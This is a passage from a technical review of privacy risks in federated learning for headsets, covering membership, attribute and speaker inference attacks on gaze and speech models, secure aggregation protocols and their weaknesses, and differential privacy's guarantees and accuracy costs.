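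With this test, an attacker can mistake an easy record for one the model was trained on, since any competent model will have a low loss on a clearly spoken "yes". *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with a likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that record look more like the target model's.

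In federated learning, a server that sees individual updates can also reverse an update's sign and compare the result with the record's gradient. As in *Inverting Gradients*, the comparison uses only their directions. The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. According to the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a value well above zero suggests that the client trained on the record.

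This signal weakens slowly as the batch grows. If a client takes one step on n records whose gradients have equal lengths and are all perpendicular to one another, the similarity between the update and any one of those gradients is 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 records and 0.01 for 10,000. Two random directions in a model with a million weights typically have a similarity of about 0.001, so even 0.01 would stand out. Real gradients are not perpendicular, though. Two pictures of the same eye may change the weights in similar directions, so a headset's update could match a picture of the wearer that it never trained on. The attacker would then correctly link the update to the wearer while wrongly concluding that the picture was in the training data.

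Researchers first developed membership inference tests for medical datasets, according to Carlini and colleagues. Shokri and colleagues extended them to machine-learning models in 2017, and Nasr and colleagues were the first to analyse them in federated learning.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Researchers long judged these attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure using two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first gives an attacker useful information.

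The same problem appeared in a real attack. A simple loss test on an image classifier was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, the strongest evidence of membership under this test, only 48% had been in the training data. The test was much better at identifying images that had not been in the training data.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 recordings, of which 100 were in the training data. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false flags. If the attack also finds 60 of the 100 members, 60 of its roughly 160 flags are correct. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the same 60 correct flags would be mixed with nearly 10,000 false ones.

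Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Like accuracy, AUC averages over all records, including those the attacker can only guess about.

### Membership attacks on federated training

A server that takes part in every round can collect evidence about the same record hundreds of times. In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an honest-but-curious server also uses the other clients' updates for comparison, so it doesn't have to train any models of its own.

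1. The server calculates the similarity between the record's gradient and every client's update.
2. It fits a bell curve to the values for the clients other than the target, after discarding extreme ones.
3. It calculates how far up that curve the target client's value lies.

It then averages the results over all rounds and flags the record if the average is high enough. A second version uses the loss instead of the similarity. The table gives results for one type of image network, trained by ten clients over 300 rounds. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of everyday things, and DermNet contains pictures of skin conditions.

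| Attack | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: AUC | DermNet: members found at 0.1% false positives | DermNet: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss test | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| Similarity, averaged over rounds | 44.0% | 0.85 | 19.9% | 0.63 |
| FedMIA with loss | 57.4% | 0.84 | 35.6% | 0.64 |
| FedMIA with similarity | 68.7% | 0.89 | 31.8% | 0.62 |

At this false-positive rate, FedMIA finds more than a third of the members on the skin pictures, while the simple loss test finds fewer than one in 200 on CIFAR-100. The loss test nevertheless has a slightly higher AUC (0.67) than FedMIA (0.64).

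The success rate depends heavily on the training setup. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the similarity version of FedMIA on the same type of network and the same photographs, also with ten clients, and identified only 12.4% of members. They trained for up to 100 rounds instead of 300, which gave the attacker fewer updates to average and the model less time to memorise its data.

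Clients in that test had similar mixtures of pictures, but headset wearers would not. When Bai and colleagues gave each client a different mixture, the share of members found rose from 12.6% to 76.0%. Some of this increase may come from recognising the kind of picture rather than the specific picture. If only one client has many pictures of trains, a picture of a train probably belongs to that client. On a headset, this would mean recognising whose eyes are in a picture, which is at least as serious a leak as knowing whether the headset trained on that picture.

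Other clients can attack too. In one method, which the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls gradient ascent, a participant changes its weights to raise the loss on a target record. If another client has that record, its training pushes the loss back down, and the attacker can see this in the next shared model. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares such attacks on Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays. A participant that only watched guessed membership correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% for gradient ascent and 89.7% for the paper's own tampering method. These are average accuracies, so they don't show how many patients the attacker could identify with confidence.

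A model memorises most when it has few records and a lot of detail about each. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST ran a public contest to attack federated models trained on soybean genes, with 125,767 gene variants per plant. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an entry in which the server colludes with one of the four clients. In a separate test on one client's model, with 13 members (plants in the training data) and 103 non-members, a simplified version of the LiRA attack found 12 members while wrongly flagging at most one non-member. The contest entry, which combined seven simpler attacks with the loss, found six at the same limit. Both found all 13 when allowed up to three wrong flags.

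These conditions were ideal for an attacker, since the clients had few plants and went through their data 100 times. Differential privacy adds noise to put a proven limit on membership inference. With that noise, both attacks found fewer members, and at the stricter of two settings they found none. Because each plant changes the rate by almost eight percentage points, the results show that the model leaked but don't measure precisely how much.

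### What membership reveals

Knowing that someone's gaze data helped train a general eye tracker reveals little more than that they own a headset. Membership is more sensitive when the training data come from a particular group. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease being studied.

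How strongly membership in the training data indicates a health condition depends on who else took part. A model that detects tremor from hand movements also needs examples from people without a tremor. If half the participants have one, knowing that someone took part raises the probability that they have a tremor from the rate in the general population to 50%. If the developer fine-tunes the model only on patients with a tremor, membership reveals that a person has one.

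The server's operator may not need an attack to learn who took part in training. The server has to send the model to each participating device, so the operator generally knows which devices those are. If the study is for people with Parkinson's disease, the operator also knows why they enrolled. Membership inference matters more when the attacker is another participant or someone who has only the finished model.

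The server may gain more from learning which client a recording came from. The 2021 survey calls this source inference and reports that a malicious server can do it without disrupting training. For example, an operator with a recording from a support group could look for the headset that trained on it and so link an anonymous speaker to an account. The operator would first have to get the recording, and the headset would have to have trained on it or a similar one.

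### Age and accent from one spoken sentence

An attacker can infer personal attributes without a recording of the target. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, published in October 2025, an honest-but-curious server tries to infer traits of a speaker whose device has fine-tuned a speech recogniser on a single utterance. The server has both the model it sent out and the one it got back. To find out whether the speaker has a foreign accent, it proceeds as follows.

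1. It collects public recordings of native and non-native speakers.
2. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each recording, as a client would.
3. It summarises every block of weights in each copy by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. This reduces the 244 million weights of Whisper, one of the three recognisers tested, to 1,916 numbers.
4. It averages these summaries over the native speakers and, separately, over the non-native speakers.
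5. It summarises the target's model in the same way and picks the group whose average is closer.

The experiments used public speech collections. In the recordings used for gender, age and accent, every speaker read the same English text. The recordings for emotion came from 24 actors. Those for dysarthria, which is impaired control of the muscles used in speech, came from 15 people, eight of whom had the condition because of cerebral palsy or a motor neurone disease.

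| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (18–24 or 35–44) | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native speaker | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Dysarthria | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time on each of these. The gender results are the most surprising, because gender is one of the easiest traits to hear in a voice. The researchers' explanation is that an update reflects what the model still had to learn. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had trained on 960 hours of audiobooks read by men and women who were native English speakers, so they need little adjustment for another native speaker of either sex, but a larger and more distinctive one for an unfamiliar accent.

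The researchers tested this explanation with accents. The attack on Wav2Vec2 could tell ten accents apart, including Spanish, Arabic, Korean and Russian, with at least 90% accuracy for each. They then fine-tuned the original model on 137 recordings of other people with those accents and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent, compared with about 10% for guessing. A developer could therefore reduce this leak with little extra data, and the recogniser would probably work for more people as well.

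The remedy works only for accents the developer anticipated. In a test with five new accents, the attack recognised every Japanese, Polish and Macedonian speaker and most of the Italian and German ones. The people for whom the model works worst may therefore also reveal the most about themselves when they help to improve it.

The age result is more doubtful. In *Vox-Profile*, the best model placed speakers in the right one of three age groups only 69.5% of the time, even with the recording itself. Four crude statistics per block of weights should not contain more about a speaker's age than the speech that produced them. The experiment's task was easier than *Vox-Profile*'s because it left out everyone between 25 and 34, but telling a man of 24 from one of 35 by voice is still hard. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the older and younger men used different microphones or that one group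 recorded in noisier rooms. It covered only 70 men, all native speakers.

A real headset would also train on more than one utterance. This could weaken the attack, because a longer training run changes the weights in more complicated ways. It could also strengthen the attack, because the accent stays the same while the words change, and averaging tends to preserve what is constant. The study didn't test which effect is larger.

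### Gender from emotion-recognition updates

An earlier experiment shows that gender can leak after all. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) simulated clients training a small network to recognise emotions in speech. They built comparison models from two collections of acted speech and attacked clients from a third, so the attacker didn't need recordings from the same source as the victims'. The attacker fed the updates themselves into a neural network, rather than summary statistics.

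The attack identified a client's gender from a single randomly chosen update 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, how the software represented speech and the training method. The highest figures come from two datasets with only 10 and 12 speakers, where the researchers split each speaker's data among ten clients. The third dataset is a better guide because it has 91 speakers, each treated as one client. The attack was right 70% to 87% of the time on that dataset.

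Most of the information was in the first layer. When clients used federated averaging, the first layer alone gave 70% to 94%, while the later layers gave 50% to 61%. This fits the mathematics, because the weight gradients of a fully connected first layer are mixtures of the inputs. Withholding the first layer's update would block the easiest attack, but the server could no longer improve that layer.

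Two differences between the studies could explain their opposite results for gender. The emotion network was new, so it had not already learned to handle both sexes, which supports the 2025 study's explanation. But the 2021 attack used the updates in much more detail, so a better attack on Whisper or Wav2Vec2 might recover gender too. The later study's 46% to 64% is the success rate of one simple method and doesn't show how much information the update contains.

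Feng and colleagues found that adding noise with a weak form of differential privacy (ε of 1,000) made the attack much worse on a single update, but the attack recovered when the attacker combined updates from several rounds. A server could combine updates this way from a headset that takes part repeatedly, since the wearer's traits stay the same from round to round.

### Recognising the speaker

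An update can also help identify the person whose data produced it. In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models in a federated learning framework*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) tried to match personalised speech recognisers to the speakers whose recordings had trained them. They fed the same recordings of other people into the original model and the personalised one, then compared the values inside the two networks. The differences form a "footprint" that depends on the speaker the model was personalised for.

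On a collection of TED talks, the equal error rate was 1% to 2%. This is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts strangers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects true matches. At this rate, a match is strong evidence when the attacker suspects one person, but a search through thousands of people would still return many false matches.

According to *Federated Learning for ASR based on Wav2vec 2.0* (2023), a similar attack requires the shared model, the personalised model and some speech from a known person. A headset maker running its own training would have both models, and people in shared virtual spaces can hear each other's voices. Removing account names therefore doesn't make the updates anonymous.

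### What remains in combined and finished models

All these attacks on traits and speakers need a model or update from one client. If 50 of 1,000 wearers share an accent, it may still affect the sum of all 1,000 updates, but an attacker can't tell from the sum alone which 50 have it. Combining updates protects against this kind of inference for the same reason it hid faces from DualView.

Aggregation protects less reliably against membership inference, because the attacker supplies a specific record to look for. Bai and colleagues tested the same four attacks on one client's updates and on the combined model of a group of clients. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

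| Attack | One client | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| FedMIA with similarity | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| SeqMIA | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Loss-Series | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| FTA-C | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Bai and colleagues describe this as a noticeable reduction. The two attacks that had found the most members did noticeably worse on the combined model, but the other two did slightly better. Loss-Series tracks how the loss on a record changes over the rounds, and a combined model can still fit its training records unusually well. These groups came from a system of ten clients, and a group of thousands would dilute each record's influence much more.

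An attacker who has only the finished model can't observe its training. Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA in this setting, letting the attacker train 256 comparison models. On one image dataset, LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images, cut this share to 2.7%. Also starting from a model trained on other data, as is now common, cut it to 0.5% and made the model more accurate.

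The flags also became less reliable. With the measures against overfitting, if an attacker used only the comparison models to set a very strict threshold, about 91% of the flagged candidates would be members if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in 100 was. A wearer flagged on such evidence could plausibly deny membership. These results apply to models trained in one place and attacked from outside, so they offer little reassurance about a server that can observe every round of federated training.

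Speech models can leak membership at this stage too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have inferred it from speech recognisers, general speech models and speaker-recognition systems. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this to voice-cloning software. They give the software a recording and its transcript, have it say the same words, and measure how closely the result resembles the original. The resemblance tends to be closer if the recording was in the training data.

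The researchers fine-tuned three voice generators on two public collections of speech and tested them. The attack's AUC for detecting whether a speaker's recordings had been in the training data ranged from 0.80 to nearly 1. Its AUC for detecting a particular recording ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and the attack still worked when the other recordings came from the same speakers. Recordings with little silence were among the most vulnerable.

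This seems to conflict with the finding that fine-tuned models leak little, but the models were built for different purposes. An image classifier can work well without memorising any particular picture, whereas developers fine-tune a voice generator to reproduce certain voices. A headset maker that trained such a generator on wearers' speech would therefore face a greater risk than one training a command recogniser, whether or not the training was federated. The same test could also help a wearer who suspects that a company used their voice without permission, since it needs only recordings of that person and the ability to query the model.

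## Secure aggregation and differential privacy: guarantees and costs

Most of the attacks that recognised faces or inferred accents needed access to an individual client's update. Training needs only the sum of the updates, which secure aggregation lets the server calculate without seeing any individual one. The sum and the finished model can still reveal something about the people whose data went into them, and differential privacy limits how much.

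### Masks that cancel

Many secure-aggregation protocols build on a design that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

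Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 10 and 8. A and B agree on the mask 5, A and C on 9, and B and C on 4.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +5 +9 | 17 |
| B | 10 | −5 +4 | 9 |
| C | 8 | −9 −4 | −5 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

A real update has millions of numbers, each with its own masks. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, −5 becomes 95, and 17 + 9 + 95 = 121 wraps around to 21. If every mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is every number a client sends, and the server learns nothing from a single message.

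To send less data, each pair of users agrees only on a short secret, from which both generate the same long list of masks. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each user would transfer 1.73 times as much data as without masks.

If a headset loses its connection or runs out of battery before sending its number, the masks no longer cancel. If C drops out, for example, the server has 17 + 9 = 26, which is the true sum of 13 plus C's masks, 9 and 4. Each client therefore splits the secret behind its masks into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. A set number of shares recovers the secret, but any fewer reveal nothing. The server collects enough shares from A and B to work out C's masks and subtracts them.

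But C's message may only be late. If −5 then arrives, the server already has the masks and can calculate −5 + 9 + 4 = 8, which is C's update. Each client therefore also adds a private mask and distributes shares of it. The other clients will release shares of a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or of its private mask if it didn't, but never both.

A dishonest server could tell some clients that C dropped out and others that it didn't, and so collect both kinds of share. Requiring shares from more clients prevents this. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, a threshold of more than half the clients is enough against an honest-but-curious server, but it has to rise to two-thirds if the server may lie about dropouts.

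The work also grows quickly with the number of clients, since 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. Some later protocols pair each client with only a few others. In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) replace the masks with a small committee of clients, who receive shares of everyone's updates and add them up. They report that their protocol is 4.6 times as fast as the previous best for 100,000 clients with 100,000 numbers each. The protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server. Because the server picks the committee, a malicious server could fill it with clients under its control.

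### Splitting updates among several servers

PrivatEyes, a method Elfares and colleagues proposed for training gaze models, uses several servers instead of masks between clients. Each client splits its update into random shares and sends one to each server. For example, with three servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 23, a client might split an update of 3 into 5, 17 and 4, which add up to 26, or 3 after wrapping. Even if two servers compare their shares, they learn nothing about the update, because the missing share could bring the total to any number.

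Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and the servers' totals together give the sum of the updates. The updates stay private if at least one server is honest. The protocol's checks stop the training if a server alters the data or the calculation.

The table shows the cost with three servers and ten rounds of training. The time and data figures are for the ordinary eye images.

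| | All data in one place | Plain federated training | PrivatEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 357.0 s | 357.2 s | 411.9 s |
| Data sent | 909 MB in total | 1 MB per round | 7 MB per round |
| Gaze error, ordinary eye images (15 people) | 6.3° | 7.6° | 7.6° |
| Gaze error, close infrared images (32 people) | 0.8° | 2.1° | 2.1° |
| Gaze error, images from 1,474 people | 4.0° | 4.7° | 4.7° |

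PrivatEyes took about 15% longer than plain federated training and was equally accurate, because both methods calculate the same sum. Federated training was less accurate than training on pooled data. On the infrared images, which most resemble a headset's, the error rose from 0.8 to 2.1 degrees, enough to make small buttons harder to select by looking. Accuracy fell less with data from 1,474 people.

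Hiding the individual updates reduced the number of people that judges could recognise in the face experiment from 15 to none. But this protection requires one honest server, so it depends on which organisations run the servers. If a headset maker runs all three, it can put the shares back together. Elfares and colleagues suggest that a body people trust, such as a research institute, could run one of them.

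*DSFL* (2025) describes a flaw in an earlier two-server secure aggregation design that could let a single user who colluded with one server expose every other user's update.

### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation is designed to let the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) points out that a client's update is hidden only by the other clients' updates, so its protection depends on them. In a group of two, either client can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.

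Some evidence for secure aggregation is weaker than it looks. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), a membership attack had a precision of up to 70% on plain updates and about 50%, no better than guessing, with secure aggregation. But the attack examined one client's masked update, which looks random by design, so the result confirms that the masks work without showing what the sum of the clients' updates reveals.

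Tests have found that combined data can still leak information. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) inferred from aggregate location statistics whether a particular person was included, and found that the regularity of the data affected the attack. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a server extracted general features of the clients' data from summed gradients.

Repeated rounds give the server more sums, which it can sometimes combine to work out individual updates. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) gives an example with three clients, two of whom take part in each round. If they sent the same updates as in the earlier example each time, the server would see A + B = 13, B + C = 18 and A + C = 11. It could then calculate A's update as (13 + 11 − 18) / 2 = 3, and the other two in the same way.

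The example assumes that each client sends the same update every time, but real updates change as the model does. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) recovered individual updates from many sums, using records of how often each client took part. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) states that this attack works only if the server keeps sending the same model and clients keep training on the same data. It adds that in large systems most users probably take part only once.

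An attacker doesn't need the whole update to infer a trait, though. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that isolates a few features of a client's updates and combines them over many rounds. Like the attack on gender, it works better because a wearer's traits don't change between rounds.

### Fake clients and altered models

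A malicious server can isolate one client's update by inventing the other clients. If 999 of the 1,000 clients in a round are fake, the server knows their updates and can subtract them from the sum. In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, clients can't verify one another's identity, and the server relays the keys they use to agree on masks, so it could pose as other users. Bonawitz and colleagues consider this tolerable, partly because the code for that step is small enough for outsiders to audit.

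Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built a stricter version of secure aggregation in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* and tested it in simulations with 10, 40 and 70 clients. The server must commit to one list of keys, and clients release their shares only after enough other clients have confirmed in signed messages who is taking part. These checks added computation and communication, and they rely on clients registering honestly at the start.

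That is reasonable for hospitals, which can check who their partners are. A headset could use a key stored in its hardware to prove that it is genuine, but a maker that also runs the server could issue keys to headsets that don't exist.

Pasquini and colleagues found an attack that needs no fake clients. The server sends the target an ordinary model and everyone else an altered one that produces a gradient of zero. For example, it can set the biases of a ReLU layer so low that every neuron outputs zero for any input, which keeps the layer's weights from changing. If A is the target, B and C contribute 0 instead of 10 and 8, and the sum is just A's value, 3. The masks still cancel, and the attack works for any number of users, because the server controls what goes into the sum without breaking the protocol that calculates it.

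Zeroing every gradient would be fairly easy to notice. A less noticeable version zeroes only a few entries, perhaps two out of millions, and alters the target's model so that those entries change only if the target's data have a chosen property. This lets the server find out whether a certain recording was in the target's training data.

A good countermeasure would be to calculate each mask partly from a fingerprint of the model. The masks would then cancel only between clients that received the same model. A server could still alter the model in the same way for everyone. PrivatEyes should resist both kinds of tampering if at least one server is honest, because the servers calculate each new model jointly and the protocol stops if one of them cheats.

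*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes to reveal an entry of the sum only if a minimum number of honest clients contributed to it, so an entry that only the target contributed to would stay hidden. But the method reveals to the server which entries each client changed. In the model that McMahan and colleagues warned about, which has one input per dictionary word, that alone would show which words each person had typed.

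Even if all of this works, everyone who receives the finished model can study it, and secure aggregation does not limit what they can find.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a calculation can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data, let M be a training method that uses randomness, and let R be any set of possible finished models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every R,

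Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, every finished model is as likely with the person's data as without it. A larger ε allows these probabilities to differ more. The term δ allows for rare failures of this limit, and developers set it very low, for example to one in a billion.

The definition gives a ceiling on what an attacker can learn about membership. Suppose the attacker initially thinks that someone's data were used with probability p. After seeing the model, and ignoring δ, their certainty can be at most

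e^ε · p / (e^ε · p + 1 − p)

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4.5 | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| 7.2 | 99.93% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee lets an attacker become suspicious but not sure, while at ε = 8 it allows near certainty. These are worst-case limits that hold even if the attacker knows everyone else's data, and real attacks usually learn much less. Even ε = 1,000 weakened the attack that inferred gender from speech updates when the attacker had only one update. But protection at such a high ε comes from the limits of known attacks, and a better attack could remove it.

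Each release also adds to the total privacy loss, as *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) explains. By the simplest rule, 12 monthly models trained on the same people's data at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 12. Finer accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each release. A company that releases a new model every month but states ε for only one therefore leaves out most of the total loss.

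### Clipping and noise

Federated averaging needs two changes to satisfy differential privacy. Each client shortens its update if it exceeds a set length, and random noise is added to the sum of the updates.

1. The client trains as usual and calculates its change in weights, Δ.
2. It multiplies Δ by min(1, C / ‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update and C is the longest length allowed.
3. The server or a secure-aggregation protocol adds up the clipped updates.
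4. Someone adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation z · C to every number in the sum.
5. The server divides by the number of clients and updates the model.

With a clipping limit of C = 1, clipping scales an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, one extreme update could stand out whatever the amount of noise. Clipping limits the effect any one person can have, so developers can choose the noise multiplier z to hide it.

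The noise added to the sum of clients' updates doesn't grow with the number of clients, so the noise in the average shrinks as more clients take part. If the noise multiplier z and the clipping bound C are both 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 for 100 clients and 0.00001 for 100,000. Averaging preserves what most clients' updates have in common, so protecting privacy reduces accuracy much less in a large group.

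Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that differences between clients' data undermine differential privacy. The guarantee holds however much the data differ, but the harm to training depends on those differences. Clipping shortens the largest updates most, and these probably come from people the model doesn't yet serve well, such as speakers with an unfamiliar accent. The model then learns less from them than from everyone else.

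### Protecting a person rather than a recording

Developers can apply the guarantee to single records instead of to one person, so that D and D′ differ in one spoken sentence or one second of gaze. This needs less noise but protects very little on a headset.

An hour of wear contains 3,600 one-second gaze recordings from one person. If each recording has a guarantee of ε = 1, the simple rule for groups of records gives ε = 3,600 for the hour, which is effectively no limit. An attacker may be unable to tell whether a particular second was in the training data and still be certain that the wearer's data was used.

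*Federated Marginal Personalization for ASR Rescoring* (2020) personalised a speech recogniser with differential privacy and reports that the word error rate worsened by less than 1% at ε of 0.5 or more. But it used the weaker form of guarantee, which covers single utterances. The paper says that a guarantee covering each user would be better, because someone may say a sensitive word many times.

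To protect all of a user's data together, the client clips the total model update computed from that data. The same limit applies whether the wearer contributed ten seconds or ten hours of data.

Bystanders don't get the same protection, because the guarantee is defined for each headset's owner. If ten colleagues wear headsets around someone without one, that person's voice may be in all ten users' data. A guarantee of ε = 1 per user could then be as weak as ε = 10 for the bystander.

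### Accuracy on speech

The best measurements on data like that from a headset come from speech. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023), Pelikan, Azam and colleagues at Apple and Purdue University trained a speech recogniser with about 250 million weights. They started from a model trained on 100 hours of audiobooks, then simulated federated training on about 1,600 hours of English from Common Voice, treating each of the 34,753 speakers as a client. About 1,024 clients took part in each of roughly 2,000 rounds.

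The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The ranges cover two ways of clipping.

| Training | Word error rate | ε for the 34,753 speakers | ε with a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model only | 61.2% | – | – |
| Federated, no noise | 19.1% | No limit | No limit |
| Federated, less noise | 20.4–21.2% | 120 million | 7.2 with 70 million users |
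| Federated, more noise | 23.7–25.0% | 11 million | 4.5 with 7 million users |

Nobody has trained this recogniser with an ε of 7.2 or 4.5, and the privacy guarantee for the speakers in the experiment was meaningless. The same amount of noise would give those ε values with millions of users and about 205,000 of them in each training round. Pelikan and colleagues assume that the error rate would stay the same at that scale.

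That assumption may be about right, since a larger group would also average out chance differences between clients. But seventy million is probably far more headsets than any maker has in regular use, and few makers could get 205,000 of them to train in the same round. A company with 100,000 active headsets would have to accept a much larger ε or a much worse recogniser.

The calculation of ε also takes into account that most users aren't picked in any given round. This strengthens the guarantee only against someone who doesn't know which users were picked. The server's operator generally does know, so the guarantee against the operator is weaker than the table suggests.

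Some layers of the network have much smaller updates than others, and the noise obscured these smaller updates. Giving each layer its own clipping limit reduced the error rate at the lower noise level from 31.1% to 21.2%, with the same privacy guarantee.

Elfares and colleagues say that differential privacy often makes gaze data less useful, and that attempts to avoid this by fitting the noise to a particular dataset have led to very weak guarantees. They hid the updates instead, which did not reduce accuracy but does not limit what the finished gaze model reveals.

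### Who adds the noise

Where noise is added determines whom it protects against. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise needed in the sum. If each of n clients adds that much noise to its own update, the sum's noise has a standard deviation of √n · σ rather than n · σ, because independent errors partly cancel. With 10,000 clients, that is still 100 times as much as necessary.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum of 10,000 updates | Who sees an update without noise | What the wearer has to trust |
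|---|---|---|---|
| Each headset, enough to protect itself | 100σ | Nobody | The headset's software |
| The server | σ | The server | The server's operator |
| Each headset, a small share, with secure aggregation | σ | Nobody | That enough other clients are real and add their share |
| Several servers together | σ | Nobody | That the servers don't collude |
| Secure hardware in the server | σ | A sealed program | The chip's maker and the program |

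If the server adds the noise, the guarantee covers only what the server publishes. The server's operator still receives every update and could run DualView or any of the other attacks on it.

Adding noise on the headset removes that problem but greatly reduces accuracy. Combining it with secure aggregation is a good compromise. With 10,000 clients, each adds noise of only σ/100, and the noise in the sum reaches the full σ. If half the clients fail to add theirs, the total falls to 0.71σ, so designers have to allow for some dropouts.

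This combination also weakens Pasquini and colleagues' attack. A server can make the other clients' gradients zero, but those clients still add their noise, so the target's clipped update has nearly the full amount of noise added to it. Fake clients remain a threat because they can omit their noise.

Servers can also generate the noise jointly. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers do this and compare fingerprints of the resulting model. If one server tampers with the sum, the fingerprints don't match.

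Secure hardware is a part of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Before sending an update, a headset can check a signed statement of which program is running there. The program sums the updates, adds noise and releases only the result. This is faster than most cryptography, but the protection depends on a physical device in the operator's building, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware through side channels.

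### Defences without a guarantee

Because noise reduces accuracy, researchers keep looking for changes to the gradient that hide the data with less loss of accuracy. One is pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero. Another, Soteria, masks the entries in one layer that reveal most about the input. Neither limits what an attacker could learn in principle, and pruning did poorly in Huang and colleagues' tests.

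Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat all these methods as functions applied to the gradient so they can compare them mathematically. They explain that ordinary noise hurts because the true gradient shrinks near the end of training but the noise doesn't, so the noise keeps pushing the model away from the best solution. The remaining error grows with the square of both the noise level and the clipping limit.

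Their alternative, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so every step still moves partly in the right direction. They report a better balance between accuracy and protection against reconstruction than earlier defences. But NODE keeps the similarity between the altered and true gradients fixed, and some membership attacks measure that similarity.

Their general test of safety also has a gap, because it measures how far the defence moves the gradient. Doubling every entry would move it a long way, but an attacker who knew about the doubling could undo it by halving the entries. Studies that test gaze and motion defences against "oblivious" attackers have the same weakness.

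In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each client keep part of its model private, along with a list of numbers specific to that client. The client shares only a second network, which generates the rest of the model from those numbers. They report strong protection against reconstruction with competitive accuracy. But the shared network still learns from the client's data, so its updates may well carry traits such as accent, and the method has no ε to bound this leakage.

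These defences may be worth adding when they cost little, but a company shouldn't rely on them alone.

### What even perfect privacy allows

Differential privacy compares the outcome when a person takes part with the outcome when they don't. It doesn't guarantee that others will learn nothing about that person.

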